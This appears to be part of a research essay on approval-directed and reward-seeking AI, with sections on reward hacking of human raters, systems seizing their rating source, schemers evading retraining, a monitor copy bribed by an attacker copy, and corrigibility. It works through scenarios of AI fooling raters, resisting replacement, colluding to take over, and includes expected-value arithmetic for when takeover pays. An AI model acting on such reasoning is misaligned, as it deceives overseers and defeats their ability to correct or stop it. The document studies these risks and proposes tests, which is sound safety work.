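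### What an accurate predictor learns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher pessimistic about alignment, objects that learning human ratings accurately means learning their errors too. People's mistakes follow patterns, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts when they will be fooled. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue between the researchers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, quotes the argument in full.

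Suppose raters approved 100 reports, of which 90 were accurate and 10 were false but well written. A predictor that had learned "raters approve of accurate reports" would wrongly predict disapproval of the 10 false ones. A predictor that had learned "raters approve of reports that look accurate to them" would predict all 100 ratings correctly. More data and better training would therefore favor the second rule. An agent that searched hard for the highest predicted rating would then find the cases where raters are most wrong, and Yudkowsky expects the result to be fatal if the agent is powerful enough.

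Tyre asks why a predictor that is slightly off should be so dangerous. Wentworth replies that small errors are fine as long as the predictor is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and strong optimization will steer a system toward those situations. He also points out that Yudkowsky's argument describes what happens if a system optimizes hard for ratings, and doesn't address whether training would produce such a system.

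Wentworth thinks it would. He expects a capable system to learn both a fairly human concept of happiness and an accurate model of how people rate things. When the two conflict during training, following the model of the ratings earns more reward, so training strengthens the motive to follow it. Tyre is only partly persuaded, because a system might learn that hurting people is bad before it knows anything about its raters, and that lesson might survive.

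Christiano does not appear to have answered this version of the objection directly, but his essay discusses a similar problem. He accepts that Arthur, in maximizing Hugh's approval, might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because Hugh doesn't understand them. He proposes making Arthur's internal decisions depend on Hugh's approval as well. Arthur would then run a search only if Hugh approved of running it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for ways to fool him.

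This reply is coherent, but it depends on a design that may be hard to build. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether an intelligent agent could work this way without pursuing goals internally. He also warns against searching for agents by testing only their behavior, because an agent that maximizes reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere. RLHF starts from a pretrained model and adjusts it gradually, so it is not a blind search, but it still scores outputs and not the reasons behind them. Christiano's case for Arthur therefore gives little assurance about a model trained with RLHF.

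### When wanting ratings leads to seizing control

The argument that approval is dangerous assumes a system that chooses actions by how much they will raise its ratings. Once capable enough, it may get higher ratings by controlling their source than by earning them. Wentworth imagines it locking the raters into mechanical suits that always press the thumbs-up button, or breaking into the software and filling the database with approvals. Such a system would have reason to resist retraining or replacement, which could end its supply of ratings.

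That conclusion depends on at least three premises.

*An approval-seeking model has a reason to seize control of its ratings only if it values high ratings as an outcome.* Arthur uses Hugh's judgment to choose between actions and gains nothing by changing what Hugh says later. A model that has only picked up habits its raters liked, as Turner expects, also has no reason to seize anything.

A system that seeks high ratings has reason to take control only if it has a good enough chance of succeeding and staying in control. Otherwise, ordinary work is the better way to earn ratings.

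For a takeover to benefit an approval-seeking system, the system's time horizon has to be long enough for the plan to work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) discusses systems that seek reward only on the current episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward. Such a system has little time for a takeover if an episode is one short task, but a takeover becomes more plausible if the system treats its whole deployment as one episode.

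If a system cares about its score on future tasks, the prospect of correction can supply most of its motive to seize control of its ratings. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 points per task, seizing the rating system earns 1 point per task, and a failed attempt earns nothing. For a system that cares only about the current task, seizing control is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. The same is true for a system that cares about the next 100 tasks and expects to do them all. But if that system expects its developers to replace it after 10 tasks, honest work will earn only 9 points. Seizing control would earn 100 points if it also prevented the replacement, so it would be worth attempting at any chance of success above 9 percent.

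Developers could punish any attempt to seize control during training, but Wentworth doubts that this would be enough. A system that understood its training might avoid trapping simulated raters because the real raters would mark it down, and then trap the real raters when it could. It would need an accurate model of where its ratings come from, but wouldn't need to plan beyond the current episode. This assumes that the system reasons explicitly about ratings, whereas Tyre notes that GPT-4 seemed closer to a collection of rules of thumb.

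### Two reasons to please a grader

Models that reliably please their graders may do so for different reasons. A terminal reward-seeker pursues a high score for its own sake, while an instrumental reward-seeker pursues one as a means to something else. For example, it may seek high scores because low ones could lead developers to retrain or withdraw it. Researchers often call an instrumental reward-seeker a schemer. The experiments on o3 that measured reward-seeking fit both motives, because either kind of model would respond to new information about what its grader prefers.

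The difference matters when developers try to correct the model. Suppose they find that it hides failures and retrain it with a grader that rewards honest reports. An instrumental reward-seeker only needs to learn that this grader rewards honesty. Once it reports honestly, it gets full marks, and the score creates no pressure to change its underlying aim. The developers would see the behavior they wanted even though they had not really corrected the model.

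Retraining could fail with a terminal reward-seeker too. It might learn to be honest where it expects an honest grader and to finish the task by any means where it expects a different grader. But it has no hidden long-term plan to protect, so it may be easier to catch.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" for detecting a reward-seeking model. Developers truthfully offer the model full control over its own reward and training inside an isolated environment. A model that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers may then not deploy it. A schemer should decline to avoid being detected. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it might reasonably suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it not to accept.

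Detecting a bad motive is easier than replacing it. If developers keep training against whatever the test reveals, the model may learn to distrust the offer. Redwood Research also worries that this pressure could produce influence-seekers, which want to keep shaping how the deployed AI behaves and will give up reward to do so. An influence-seeker would want to avoid correction, so it would pass the honest test because failing could get it removed.

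Redwood uses the term "fitness-seeker" for this wider family of systems, which want reward, influence in deployment or something closely tied to them. One reason it gives why training might favor them over schemers is that a schemer has to keep reasoning about a distant goal that doesn't affect its score, and training may let that extra reasoning fade. None of this is backed by an experiment in which training against reward-seeking produced an influence-seeker, so it is a reason to keep some tests out of training but not a forecast of what training will produce.

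### Serving whoever can promise reward

If a system works for reward, it has no special reason to obey the people who currently rate it. Anyone who can credibly promise more reward might be able to steer it, including someone who has never had access to its training.

Suppose a distant party asks for a favor that would lower the system's score from its present grader by 1 point, and promises 1,000 points later. If the system simply adds up expected points, it should accept when it thinks the promise has more than a 0.1 percent chance of being kept. If the favor would not lower its present score, almost any credible promise is enough, and the developers' ratings put no pressure on the system to refuse.

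Redwood Research considers a version of this in which one copy of a model monitors another. The monitor would normally report an attack because reporting earns reward, but the attacking copy might persuade it that a successful takeover would bring it a much larger reward afterward. Once in control, the attacker could easily provide that reward. Redwood suggests not storing the monitor's records, which would make it harder to go back and reward that particular run.

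A bribe of future reward works only on a system that can understand who is offering it, judge whether the offer is credible, and care about reward beyond the present episode. Arthur should refuse such a bribe because Arthur is guided by Hugh's judgment rather than by reward, which anyone could supply, and Hugh would disapprove of taking it. This protection depends on Arthur having a correct idea of who Hugh is.

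### Approval as a human motive

People also want approval, and most do not try to seize control of those who give it. Steven Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might be made safe, proposed in 2025 that this is because the brain has an innate drive that makes it pleasant to be liked and to do things that admired people would approve of. He calls this drive Approval Reward. In his account, the pleasure carries over to times when nobody is watching, when people feel it as pride.

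In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes connects this drive to Christiano's idea. He describes Alex, who admires someone who values honesty. Alex could win this person's approval by faking honesty, but just thinking about the plan feels bad because he imagines how the person would judge it now, before any deception could affect them. Byrnes takes this as a sign that approval-directed choice is compatible with general intelligence, though he thinks Christiano's methods for building it would not work well.

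But Byrnes does not know whether the human example leads to a safe design. People can't inspect the billions of plans an AI system might consider, so the system would need a learned stand-in for its overseer, which could come to differ from the real person. The stand-in would also be limited by what the overseer knows, so it could not separate good plans from bad ones if the system were inventing a technology the overseer had never heard of.

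In other writing from 2026, Byrnes also argues that a system motivated by immediate approval would flatter people, and that one motivated by their eventual approval might brainwash them. He suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He takes seriously the possibility that people behave decently partly because they might be caught, and a system would be less likely to be caught as it became more powerful. He thinks some forms of pride could survive that change, however.

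The evidence from humans about correction is also mixed. Byrnes observes that people sometimes stand by their principles when they expect everyone around them to disapprove. Their imagined judge matters more to them than the people present. This makes them harder to bribe or flatter, but also harder to correct when their principles are wrong. An AI system with the same kind of pride might refuse an order to lie and, for the same reason, refuse to be retrained.

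Byrnes's argument is about possible future systems with a brain-like design, so it doesn't settle how language models work. He thinks language models show some signs of this motive because they learned from human writing, but he takes no position on whether it would last as the models become more capable. He doesn't expect systems built mainly on reinforcement learning to have anything like it unless the programmers deliberately add it. He thinks pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules would teach it to want to be seen following them.

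### Naming whom to obey

A more direct approach is to make corrigibility the system's only goal. Max Harms proposed this in 2024 under the name *Corrigibility as Singular Target*. The system would aim to keep a designated person or group, called the principal, able to understand, correct and stop it. It would have no separate goal that shutdown could frustrate.

A corrigible system is designed to obey a specified principal, whereas approval training teaches a system to please its raters. These aims conflict when the truth is unwelcome. If a system finds a flaw in itself that would embarrass its principal, one that seeks approval might keep quiet, but a corrigible one should report the flaw so that the principal can fix it. The raters would also have no authority over the finished system unless they were the principal.

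The hard part of the proposal is training a system to have corrigibility as its goal. If developers use ratings to do this, raters will have to recognize corrigible behavior, and they may reward a system that only looks obedient. Training could then bring back all the problems with ratings, even though the finished system is not meant to seek high ratings. The proposal also doesn't settle who the principal should be, and a system that perfectly obeys a dangerous person is itself dangerous.

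### Predictions that could be tested now

The competing accounts predict different behavior in some situations that researchers could create for present-day models:

| Test | Model follows its overseer's present judgment | Model wants reward for its own sake | Model pleases graders to protect another aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can raise a later rating by doing something the overseer would reject today | Declines | Accepts if the later rating counts for it | Accepts if this helps its aim and seems safe |
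| Developers make a genuine offer of control over its own reward | Declines if the overseer would disapprove | Accepts | Declines to keep its cover |
| It learns that its graders have no power over its future | Behaves as before | Still tries to please them | Has less reason to please them |
| A stranger credibly promises a large reward later | Declines if the overseer would disapprove | Accepts if it cares about later reward | Accepts if this helps its aim |

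No single row is enough to identify a model's aim, because a model that declines control over its reward could be following its overseer's judgment or hiding another aim. Researchers would also need to change what the model believes about its graders' power. They could do this with synthetic documents, as Højmark and colleagues did for beliefs about graders' preferences.

The same method could test whether retraining changes more than a model's knowledge of its grader. Researchers could take a model like the late o3 checkpoint, whose honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded, train it to be honest, and then repeat the two-copy comparison. If the training had made the model value honesty for its own sake, the gap between the two copies should shrink. If it had only taught the model what one grader rewarded, giving the model a new belief about the grader should make it dishonest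 again.

To test shutdown, researchers could teach one copy of a model that its overseers want it to stop as soon as it is asked, and another that they want it to finish its task first. They would then ask both to stop partway through a task, varying how much reward a copy would lose by stopping. If Christiano is right, each copy will do what it believes its overseers want, however much reward it loses. If the first copy stops when little reward is at stake but carries on when a lot is, it puts reward ahead of its overseers' approval. A copy that always stops would be weaker evidence for Christiano, because a model that seeks ratings may comply simply because it cannot prevent the shutdown.
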